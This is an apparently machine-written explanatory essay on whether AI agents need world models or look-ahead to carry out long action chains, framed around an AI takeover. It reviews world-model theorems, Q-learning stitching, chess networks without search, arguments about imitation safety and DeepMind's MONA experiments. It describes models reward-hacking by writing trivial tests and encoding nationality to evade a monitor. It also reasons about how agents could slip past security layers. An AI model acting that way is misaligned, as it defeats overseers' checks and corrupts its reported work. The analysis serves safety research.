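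A goal is built from sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies some desired states or actions and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form an ordered sequence, and sequences can be joined by "or". For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps that must all work, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Depth doesn't measure time, since "eventually reach the engineer" is one sub-goal however long the walk takes.

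The theorem covers any agent that is a deterministic policy, meaning it takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It makes no assumptions about how the agent was trained, how it works inside or whether it is rational. It only requires competence, which Richens and colleagues measure by a failure rate d. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 60% of the time, a robot with d = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

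### Theorem 1

For any agent that meets this condition with n greater than 1, Theorem 1 states that its policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ]

For a transition that happens half the time, 2P(1 − P) is 0.5. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth up to 51, the error is then at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. The table shows how the bound changes with depth and failure rate.

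| Goal depth n | Largest error if d = 0.1 | Largest error if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.67 (no constraint) |
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

An agent with a failure rate of d = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on every goal. But if it meets even that standard on goals of depth 5,001, its policy must encode the probability to within about 0.03. For any failure rate below 1, deep enough goals make the error as small as one likes. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents.

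The top row is closer to the 12-step takeover discussed earlier. If an agent is good at every goal up to 12 deep, the theorem guarantees only that it encodes the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to within 0.22. It guarantees nothing for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, since any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value of 0.5. An agent may know more than this, because the theorem only sets a minimum, which is low for chains of modest length.

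The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with n = 51 and d = 0.1 might encode its probability with an error of 0.0067, more than six times the true value. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition. That could matter a great deal in a takeover attempt, where the agent might take thousands of actions that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting a guard.

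### How either-or questions reveal the model

The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two incompatible goals and watching its first move. Take a machine with a reset button that works with probability 0.3. The agent has to press the button on ten occasions, returning to the machine each time, and it can satisfy the overall goal in two ways:

- pull the left lever first, and then have at most k of the ten presses work
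- pull the right lever first, and then have more than k of them work

When k is 0, the right lever is the better choice, because at least one press will work 97% of the time. When k is 2, the right lever is still better, by 62% to 38%. When k is 3, the left lever is better, by 65% to 35%. A perfect agent therefore switches levers at k = 3, and dividing 3 by 10 gives the probability, 0.3. The method needs only the agent's first pull in answer to each question, so the agent never has to press the button, and the method could work on a system whose weights its developer keeps secret.

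An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point. If d is 0.5, it can choose the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It might then switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. With 100 presses, it must switch between k = 28 and k = 32, so the estimate is between 0.28 and 0.32. Each press adds two sub-goals and the lever adds one, so 100 presses make a goal of depth 201. Deeper goals therefore compensate for poor performance.

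The construction also explains why the theorem holds for agents in an act-observe loop. Feedback can't help the agent choose a lever, because the first pull commits it to one of the two goals before it has seen any presses. An agent that could start again after a bad choice would not need to know the probability in advance. So the proof relies on the kind of situation the necessity argument emphasises, where a wrong choice can't be corrected. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that an animal that must solve such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it, would have to meet the competence condition and so learn a model of its world.

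### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless when n is 1, because it then divides by zero. Theorem 2 shows that a better proof would not fix this. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

An agent with an immediate goal only needs to know which action is best. Someone who wants a lift to arrive needs to know which button to press, but not whether it works 90% or 20% of the time. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good, so a policy can be perfect whatever the probabilities are.

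An agent that takes one step at a time is not necessarily myopic in this sense. If it takes each step in pursuit of a distant goal, and does so reliably across many such goals, Theorem 1 applies. Theorem 2 covers a system that someone repeatedly asks for only the next outcome. A person could lead such a system through a long chain of requests, and neither theorem implies that the system must model where the chain is going.

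### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each length, and then queried them using a simplified version of the method.

More experience made the agents better at deep goals and the recovered models more accurate. With questions up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent could keep its average failure rate to 4%. Asking the same agent deeper questions helped only up to a point. For the best-trained agents, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600, presumably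 because it was then limited by what the agents had learned.

Every agent failed some goals completely, so d is 1 and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing. The method still recovered a reasonable model, which is encouraging for applying the result to real agents, whose abilities are uneven.

The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about planning because its agents were model-based. They learned explicit estimates of the transition probabilities and used them to work out the best response to each goal. The questioning procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour alone. The experiment can't show that an agent trained without a model learns one anyway.

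### Random policies and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions, but with a tradeoff.

For random policies, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that chose between the two levers by coin toss would be at least half as successful as the best possible agent on every question, but its answers would contain no information about the button. The error bound is also looser. With d = 0.1 and goals 51 deep, the error for a fifty-fifty transition is at most about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent.

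This removes the most striking consequence of Theorem 1, that an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must still encode an accurate model. Language models usually sample each word, so agents built on them generally act at random to some degree. An AI agent that did only 40% as well as the best possible agent could fall outside the theorem altogether.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the result also holds under partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the right state and try the action again. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move. Cifuentes notes that adding a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

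The result also depends on defining goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent need not know the true dynamics. For instance, when every state looks the same to the agent, the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover the probabilities from those policies. It isn't obvious which definition suits AI agents better. People usually want real outcomes, but training can reward only the outcomes that someone or something has checked.

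Cifuentes also showed that goals with two alternatives joined by "or" are enough, where the original proof uses a very large number. For a deterministic agent that is optimal on such goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the general bound in Theorem 1.

*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, relaxes the assumptions in another way. It covers environments that the agent can see only in part (POMDPs) but that can be restarted. It shows that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of how its observations change, though not necessarily of the hidden states behind them. Resets let the same situation recur, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but much harder when the environment is a country.

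*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes a limit on an agent's average shortfall instead of competence on every goal. It considers agents that bet on future observations. To keep their losses low, their memory must distinguish between histories that call for different predictions. This does not always reveal the predictions themselves, because two agents can place identical fair bets while their situations imply different probabilities. Recovering the probabilities takes bets with varying thresholds. The agent must therefore keep the information its decisions depend on, which may be much less than a full model.

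In most of these theorems, the researcher can give the agent one goal after another and compare its answers. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the researcher can then infer the agent's world model from how its behaviour depends on its instructions. The paper instead studies agents that receive no such instructions and see only their own experience, so anything they know about the world must be in their memory. An AI agent working from a user's request over several weeks would be somewhere between the two cases.

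### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues state that Theorem 1 proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table, for example, could encode a world model without using it to plan. The experiment's environment has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states). If each probability takes 25 either-or questions, a table with about 50,000 stored first moves, plus directions from each state to every other, would pass the whole test. Anyone could extract a world model from the table, but the table itself would never predict anything, because the person or program that filled it in would have done all the predicting beforehand.

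A lookup table is impractical for an agent that has to handle every goal. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could hold an answer to each. As with Yudkowsky's rulebook, the agent would need something more compact. That could be look-ahead or habits that carry over to similar cases, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

The theorem therefore doesn't directly support the claim that an AI must look ahead, still less that it must do so by simulation inside its network. But it does bear on how easily an AI could start looking ahead. Richens and colleagues note that certain sets of simple tasks are enough to force an agent to learn the whole transition function, which in principle contains what it needs to plan for any other goal in the same environment. So even if training never rewards a takeover, an AI might acquire relevant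 knowledge from ordinary work, such as how people, payments and computer systems respond.

Richens and colleagues hope that extracting world models from capable agents will help people check whether the agents' plans are safe. But a person planning something harmful could use an extracted model just as well.

A failed extraction would not be reassuring, because an agent can have an accurate world model and still plan badly with it. Such an agent might fail the competence condition, and the method might then miss its world model.

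### One harmful goal and no way back

Theorem 1 concerns competence over a family of goals, so it does not cover a system that does one harmful thing, however effectively. A program that copies itself to every computer it can reach may cause enormous damage while being unable to pursue any other goal, and the either-or questions would reveal nothing about it.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer who starts out ignorant of an environment would learn about it from seeing a policy that is optimal for one reward function. The amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, or roughly one bit for every 43 transition probabilities. Pursuing one goal optimally therefore requires some fit between the agent and its environment,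 but far less than a world model does.

Whether takeover counts as one goal or many is debatable. If the necessity argument is right that people would resist, an AI would have to deal with many different obstacles, and an agent that could handle them all might come close to the breadth that Theorem 1 requires. But the theorem is relevant only if takeover requires this broad competence, which critics of the necessity argument dispute.

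The assumption that an agent can get from every state to every other would fail if humans permanently lost the ability to steer their future, because no sequence of actions would lead back to the world as it was. None of these papers discusses takeover in this connection, so this is an inference from their proofs. It matters because the proofs rely on being able to repeat an action. If an irreversible step can happen only once, the either-or questions reveal at most whether it is more likely to succeed than to fail. A different proof might do better, for instance by making the agent choose between the irreversible step and some repeatable event of known probability. The theorem could also still hold for the part of the world that remains reversible, which may include most of the steps leading up to a takeover.

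Theorem 1 also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, whereas people who discover an attack change passwords, rules and habits. Two of the co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, had already proved in 2024 that agents that cope with a wide enough range of changes to their environment must learn a causal model, which records what influences what. Richens and colleagues show that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging world. For example, an agent may have noticed that an alarm and a locked account always occur together. As long as nothing changes, it can plan well without knowing whether the alarm causes the lock, but it needs to know once a security team rewires the alarm.

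Both results imply that an agent's reliability is limited by how well it can learn how its environment works. Where nobody can build a good model in advance, nothing guarantees that an agent will succeed at deep goals, and Richens and colleagues conclude that it will have to learn partly by acting, no faster than the environment responds. Politics, markets and alert security teams are plausible examples. An AI attempting a takeover there would have to learn much of what it needed this way, and each lesson would take time and risk exposing it.

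## How new chains of actions can form without looking ahead

An AI agent can produce a long sequence of actions that it never practised without predicting where the sequence leads. It can react to each result as it arrives, join pieces of behaviour it learned separately, use a network trained to imitate a planner's choices, or copy plans that people have written down. All four mechanisms work in real systems, so the argument that a takeover requires prediction depends on a reason to think they would fail during a takeover.

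### Reacting to each result

An agent in an act-observe loop doesn't store its sequence of actions. Rodney Brooks built robots that worked this way, which led him to claim that the world is its own best model. In 1990 he described one of them, Herbert, which wandered around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting drinks cans. One module steered Herbert towards anything that looked like a table, and another centred it in front of a can. The arm started moving whenever the wheels were still, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

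The modules in the robot Herbert sent each other no messages. Herbert fetched a can in an orderly series of steps because each action changed what its sensors picked up next. Similarly, ants follow scent left by other ants, and scent builds up faster on shorter routes to food, so a colony can settle on a short route without any ant comparing routes. Following scent can also trap army ants in a circle, where each follows the one in front until they die of exhaustion.

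A planner whose forecasts stayed accurate over long periods would have a large advantage over such an agent. But Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that uncertainty in complicated settings grows the further ahead one forecasts, until even the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Their main example is weather forecasting, where computer simulations of the atmosphere are very useful for predictions days ahead but lose their advantage over simple averages further out.

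Barak and Edelman also cite data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They infer that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs that involve long-term strategy. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because boards and voters choose leaders for many reasons, and differences among people may reveal little about systems that process far more information than any person can.

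Barak and Edelman's essay argues against the loss-of-control scenario, not for reactive agents. They think that an AI pursuing long-term strategies would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI systems with short-term goals. If long forecasts are worth little, an agent loses little by not making them, but an elaborate takeover plan is also less likely to succeed. A planner could also avoid relying on long forecasts by forecasting a few steps, acting, and forecasting again from the result. One reader objected that showing that most long strategies fail is not enough, because an AI needs to find only one that gives it a large advantage.

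Act-observe loops have clearer limits. They need a signal after each step that indicates the next one, so they can get stuck when the only route to the goal starts by moving away from it. They also work only when mistakes do little harm, as the 12-step example showed. If an agent has 20 possible passwords and the account locks after three wrong guesses, trying them one by one will succeed only 15% of the time, however carefully the agent observes the results.

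### Joining steps that were learned separately

Stitching means joining pieces of behaviour that an agent saw separately in training into a sequence that it never saw whole. The standard way to do this is Q-learning, which gives every action in every state a stored value, Q. After each recorded step, the algorithm adjusts the value as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

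Here the agent took action a in state s, received a reward r and arrived in state s′. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the new state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and α controls how far each update moves the old value.

Suppose the training records contain two trips, one from A to B to C and the other from D to B to E. Only reaching E earns a reward, which is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Training gives the step from B to E a value of 1 and the step from B to C a value of 0. The step from A to B earns no reward, but it leads to B, where the best step has a value of 1, so its own value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that starts at A and always picks the step with the highest value will go to B and then to E, although no trip in its training took that route.

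The algorithm reaches this result gradually, as the value of the reward spreads backwards one link at a time. If α is 0.5 and the algorithm updates B-E and then A-B in each round, the value of A-B rises from 0 to 0.225, then 0.45, then 0.62, and approaches 0.9.

The "max" joins the two trips. A simpler method that scored each action by how the recorded trips ended would give A-B a value of 0, because the only trip that began at A finished at C. If another action at A had a reward of 0.1, an agent using that method would take it and never discover the route to E. An agent that only copied its records would go from A to B, then choose E about half the time.

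Stitching fails if the reward moves. If reaching C starts to be rewarded and reaching E stops, the agent will keep going to E until new experience changes its stored values, just as the cook who relied on stored values kept to the old order on a faster hob. Stitching also fails if a link is missing. If each of the 12 links in a chain had an independent 95% chance of appearing somewhere in the training records, all 12 would appear only 54% of the time. The odds would probably be lower for a takeover, because ordinary work rarely includes steps where people resist, so those links are the ones likely to be missing.

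Stored values also lead only towards things that training rewarded, and training doesn't reward takeover. This obstacle is smaller for agents that learn a separate set of values for each possible goal. Such an agent could pursue a goal it had never been given before by following the matching values, but someone or something would still have to choose that goal.

Researchers test stitching in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed records and cannot try actions itself. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a simulated four-legged robot could cross a maze after learning only from records of short trips. In the largest maze, it had to join up to eight of these trips. With the most successful of the six methods compared, the robot reached its goals about 94% of the time in a medium maze, 67% in a large one and 2% in the largest. Stitching therefore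 works, but in these tests it almost always failed when the chains were longest.

Q-learning may not be the only way to get stitching, which means joining parts of different trips into a new chain of actions. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that pass values backwards link by link with methods that learn only from how whole trips ended. Both could stitch when a neural network generalised across similar states. The methods that pass values backwards did slightly better, but using a larger network made more difference than the choice of method. If this holds more widely, developers may get stitching as a side effect of making networks bigger, even if they never choose an algorithm designed for it.

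A stored value is a prediction, since Q estimates the total reward that will follow an action, but it doesn't predict what will happen. In the example, 0.9 could mean that the agent is certain to receive the reward one step later, or that the action has a 90% chance of producing the reward immediately. Nobody could tell which from the number alone, so a stored value isn't a world model in the sense used here, which requires predicting the next state.

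*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model more broadly, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, so a set of stored values might qualify. The distinction between stored values and a world model is also less clear when an agent has values for many goals. If the goal is to be in a particular state at the next step, the correct value of an action is the probability that the action leads there. An agent with accurate values for every such goal would therefore hold a full world model, although by Theorem 2 it may not be possible to infer that model from the agent's choices alone. The agent would still not be looking ahead, because it would choose by comparing stored numbers, without working out a sequence of events.

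### Doing the search in advance

A chess engine looks ahead by trying moves and replies on an internal board. Researchers can run an engine on a huge number of positions, record its evaluations and train a network to reproduce them. The training compresses the results of many searches into the network, which can then choose a move without running the engine's search.

Board games make it possible to measure how much weaker a policy is when it doesn't look ahead. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned by repeatedly training its network to match the results of its own search. DeepMind reported in 2017 that the full program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Without search, the network was rated 3,055. That was close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui,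 but the full program would have beaten the network alone almost every time.

Later chess networks lost much less strength without search. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had the engine Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion evaluations. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these values. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones. In their own tournament, it was about 400 points weaker than Stockfish, which had a twentieth of a second per move. Later that year, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that a better-designed network could match this strength with about a thirtieth of the computation.

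The network still depended on look-ahead, but Stockfish had done it earlier, in the 15 billion judgements used for training. At a twentieth of a second each, those judgements would take one processor about 24 years. The network also had trouble in overwhelmingly won positions, where many moves had almost the same predicted value, so it could keep choosing winning moves without making progress. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in some of these cases. An agent attempting a long task could have a similar problem if it can't tell from its stored judgements which of several promising actions fits with what it has already done.

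A network described as working "without search" has no search program around it, but it may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero as it chose moves in a single pass. In selected puzzle positions, a simple probe of the network's internal activity could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on that move's destination square also had an unusually strong effect on the network's current choice. Training a network to imitate a planner may therefore teach it to do some planning itself.

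This mechanism only partly carries over to takeover. Chess has fixed rules, so an engine can examine billions of positions at no risk, but nobody has a comparable simulator of governments, markets and security teams. Developers could still compress other kinds of planning, for example by having a language model reason at length about where each decision would lead, then training a second model to directly produce the decisions that turned out well. The second model might make a sound decision without writing down any forecast, so people monitoring its reasoning for dangerous plans might find nothing. But it would be most competent in situations like those the first model had reasoned about. If people responded to it in a way the first model had never considered, the second model would need either habits that happened to fit or some look-ahead of its own.

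### Copying human plans

A language model that has learned to predict text can produce a plan because many texts contain plans. Given the text so far, it produces a continuation that a person might have written. The foresight came from the people who wrote the original plans. But Zhu points out that text also describes events and their consequences, so the same training can teach a model to predict what an action will lead to. A model that imitates people may end up predicting consequences roughly as well as they do.

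Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They also answer six objections, several of which suppose that a planner hidden inside the imitator might take over its behaviour.

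Yudkowsky objects that accurate prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about. The part of the system that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting well, and it might conclude that controlling the world would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected the computation that contains it, so the simplest account of its effects ends when the computation ends. It would have no reason to adopt a more complicated account in which its choices also affect the outside world, so it wouldn't look for ways to control it.

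Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to imitate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that this planning could arrive at controlling people as a means to its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is good but a little lazy, and that an accurate imitation would be too. They add that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. A routine might work out the keystrokes for ordering some computers, but no computers will arrive unless something presses the keys. When an AI agent has access to email and bank accounts, its software does carry out whatever the model finally outputs, so the protection depends on the claim that those outputs will resemble what a person would do.

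Another objection, which grew out of Hubinger and colleagues' work on mesa-optimizers, is that the imitator might contain a deceptive planner that behaves well only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter give two answers. First, the planner would have no evidence that its world continues after the current computation, so it would have little reason to plan for later. Second, its only useful function during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating, which "a rock could do", so further training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They say this is not a knockdown argument, because it depends on how the network is built.

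The remaining objections concern what an imitator might learn instead of imitation:

- David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might adopt the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever seized the world just to make sure of a goal, so the two rules are easy to tell apart in data about humans.
- Gwern Branwen imagined a model that concludes it is the AI in a story about AI takeover and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would not contain a plan that works.
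- Paul Christiano considered a predictor that takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are feeding it its data and could insert errors that serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that a similar explanation without these beings is simpler, so a good predictor would prefer it.

Branwen considered his story only plausible, and Christiano thought his argument was possibly right, so refuting them would not settle much. The answers to the other objections are stronger against a planner that emerges by accident than against faithful imitation of people who want power. No one has controlled all of humanity, but many people have seized control of a country, and histories and memoirs describe how they did it. A model could copy these methods without improving on them.

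Critics have also pointed out that nobody has observed what people do when they suddenly gain total power, so an imitator's behaviour in that position would be a guess. This objection weakens the argument about extinction less than it would weaken one about disempowerment, since far more people would like to rule others than would like everyone to die. One imitation of an ambitious official would probably be as limited as the official, but a million copies working at once would be in a situation that the imitated behaviour doesn't cover.

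Current systems are not pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents trained with a penalty that grows as their choices depart from those a purely predictive model would make. They conclude that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the predictive model is a learned estimate of how a trusted person would act. So even if imitation is safe, the systems that developers build on it might not be.

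### Many rules, chosen by situation

A system can combine all of these mechanisms. Some researchers, who think safety work focuses too much on mesa-optimizers, describe an agent that is mainly a long list of rules. It classifies its situation, looks up the matching routine and runs it. In their example of how this could go wrong, a simulated spacecraft learns to land on a pad marked by two flags. The pad is also red during training, and the agent learns to fire its left or right thruster depending on where the red ground is. If it later encounters a blue pad and a red crater, it will use the same skill to steer into the crater.

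The failure is competent because the agent still steers well, but toward the wrong target. It never compares possible landing sites, so a researcher who searched its network for an internal objective might not find one. The proponents think such a system could become very capable. Its routines might prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris, and the outer layer would only have to choose between them.

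Hubinger replied that an agent like this would still be a mesa-optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. He also thought that abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need search, although he was unsure. Others noted that finding the fastest route to Paris is itself a search. The proponents accept this, because they place the error in the choice of when to run the routine, and that choice is made without looking ahead even if the routine itself may look ahead. The example shows that a system can be harmful without a planner in charge, but not that it could be highly capable without any planning in its parts.

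A takeover against resistance is a harder test than landing a spacecraft, because people could respond by creating situations that no rule covers or by imitating the signals that trigger a harmless rule. Another analogy from the same debate is a prison with five independent layers of security, each of which holds 90% of the time. A prisoner who only walks through open doors will get past all five about once in 100,000 chances. A prisoner who spends an hour a day thinking about escape might make all five fail together, even though the two behave almost identically for the rest of the day. A small amount of planning could therefore matter more than a very large collection of habits.

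However, a system without plans could still get through if it had enough copies. If a million copies each had one such chance, about ten would get through, provided that the failures were independent and the failed attempts went unnoticed, or at least unanswered. A habit that spreads widely might then produce serious breaches that no copy had planned. Holding on to power afterwards would be harder, because people would know which copies had got out and would be trying to stop them. The agent would then face the problem Yudkowsky raised about rulebooks, since it would need a routine for each new way people responded.

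### Chains built by reward

Training can also build a chain of actions directly if it rewards the final result. Barak and Edelman imagined a programming AI that writes both code and the tests for its later code. It might write a bad test now, accept a lower reward and collect easy rewards afterwards. They thought this worry was unfounded if developers rewarded each task separately, because the AI would gain nothing from the later rewards.

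Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later ran a very similar experiment. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts each action according to the rewards that follow it throughout the episode, with a short-sighted method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). MONA adjusts each action according to only its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Any deliberate preparation for the future should then come from the overseer, not from the results of the agent's later actions.

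In the programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The short-sighted method led to lower measured reward but better programs, although both methods scored individual steps in the same way.

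The second experiment was about reward hacking (earning a high reward in ways the designer did not want) that evades a monitor. The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A model that relied on finances alone could earn at most 0.4 on average (0.7 − 0.3).

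The model given ordinary training exceeded this limit without triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively than Welsh applicants' and to use that tone in its decisions. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The same change had little effect on the short-sighted version, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

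The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so an agent could lose at most 0.5 by taking longer, but it would earn an extra 1 by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to do this, while fully short-sighted agents pushed in one box as intended.

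None of these results shows that the agents needed foresight when they acted. The grid experiment is the clearest case. Its main version used value iteration, an algorithm that uses the rules of the environment to work backwards from the end of an episode. The algorithm looked ahead, but the finished agent was a table of values and didn't have to simulate anything. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same task by trial and error, without giving it the rules, and it learned to block the camera too. Reward had passed back from the second box to the move that hid the hole, much as the reward at E passed back to the step from A to B.

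The evidence from the language models is less clear. The programming prompts told the model to write only code, with no reasoning, so it could not have written out a plan. It might still have anticipated its second step inside the network, and the researchers did not look for this. In the loan experiment, the researchers gave the summaries to an unchanged copy of the model and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the biased summaries worked almost as well with this copy, so writing them required little coordination with the second step. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy because it had learned to read its own hints. Neither stage requires the model to predict its decision, since training could have rewarded the two habits together.

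These chains had two steps, or a few dozen in a small grid, and the agents could retry them as often as they needed. Retrying would be much harder in a real takeover. Barak and Edelman argue that the useful signal shrinks exponentially as a chain gets longer, because every step adds another chance of a dead end. Developers may reduce this problem by rewarding intermediate steps, but nobody is likely to deliberately reward the intermediate steps of a takeover.

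Reward could still teach parts of a takeover. An agent that evades a monitor to earn more from its ordinary work is practising an act that a takeover would need. Farquhar and colleagues' method would reduce this practice, but it would also make the agent somewhat less capable by discouraging good strategies that are surprising. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and a model might still pursue a long strategy for reasons that didn't come from its reinforcement learning. The method also depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that an unchanged model made after reading each summary, the agent learned to influence those decisions, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

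## What AI agents do when they complete long tasks

A completed sequence of actions doesn't show whether the agent looked ahead or reacted to each result and relied on habits from training. To find out, researchers can examine the agent's network while it chooses an action, or read what the agent writes before it acts. So far, the clearest evidence from inside a network comes from an agent that solves small puzzles, while the largest body of written reasoning comes from language-model agents that worked for days and broke into a real company.

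### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. They trained it on 250 million moves without giving it a world model or a search program. Its network has three layers, which run three times before every move.

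Agents of this design solve more levels when they get extra time to compute, as a planner would. But a large collection of heuristics might also improve with extra time, so Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, judge them by predicting their consequences, and use the plans to guide its actions.

The researchers guessed that a planner would keep track of two facts about each square: whether the agent will later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these facts from the 32 numbers that each layer stores for a square, using the way each game actually continued as the correct answers. A probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it can't work out much by itself. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than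 probes that saw only the board, which suggests that the network already represented much of its own future path.

The probes' readings for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some routes lacked a step. As the layers ran, the network extended these routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In some levels it dropped a direct route that was blocked and built a longer one. These levels are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are examples that the researchers selected. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra runs of its layers, the readings on average became better predictions of what it did afterwards.

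A network can contain information that has no effect on its choices, as the theorems about world models showed, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. Let g stand for the 32 numbers at a square, and w for the probe's pattern for an answer such as "left" or "never". Replacing

g with g + w

pushes the network towards representing the square as having that answer.

Researchers built 200 levels of a box-pushing game in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added patterns to the agent's internal activations that marked the short route "never" and pointed the agent towards the start of the long one, then counted how often it solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

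| Layer altered | Agent walks the long path | Same, random pattern | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

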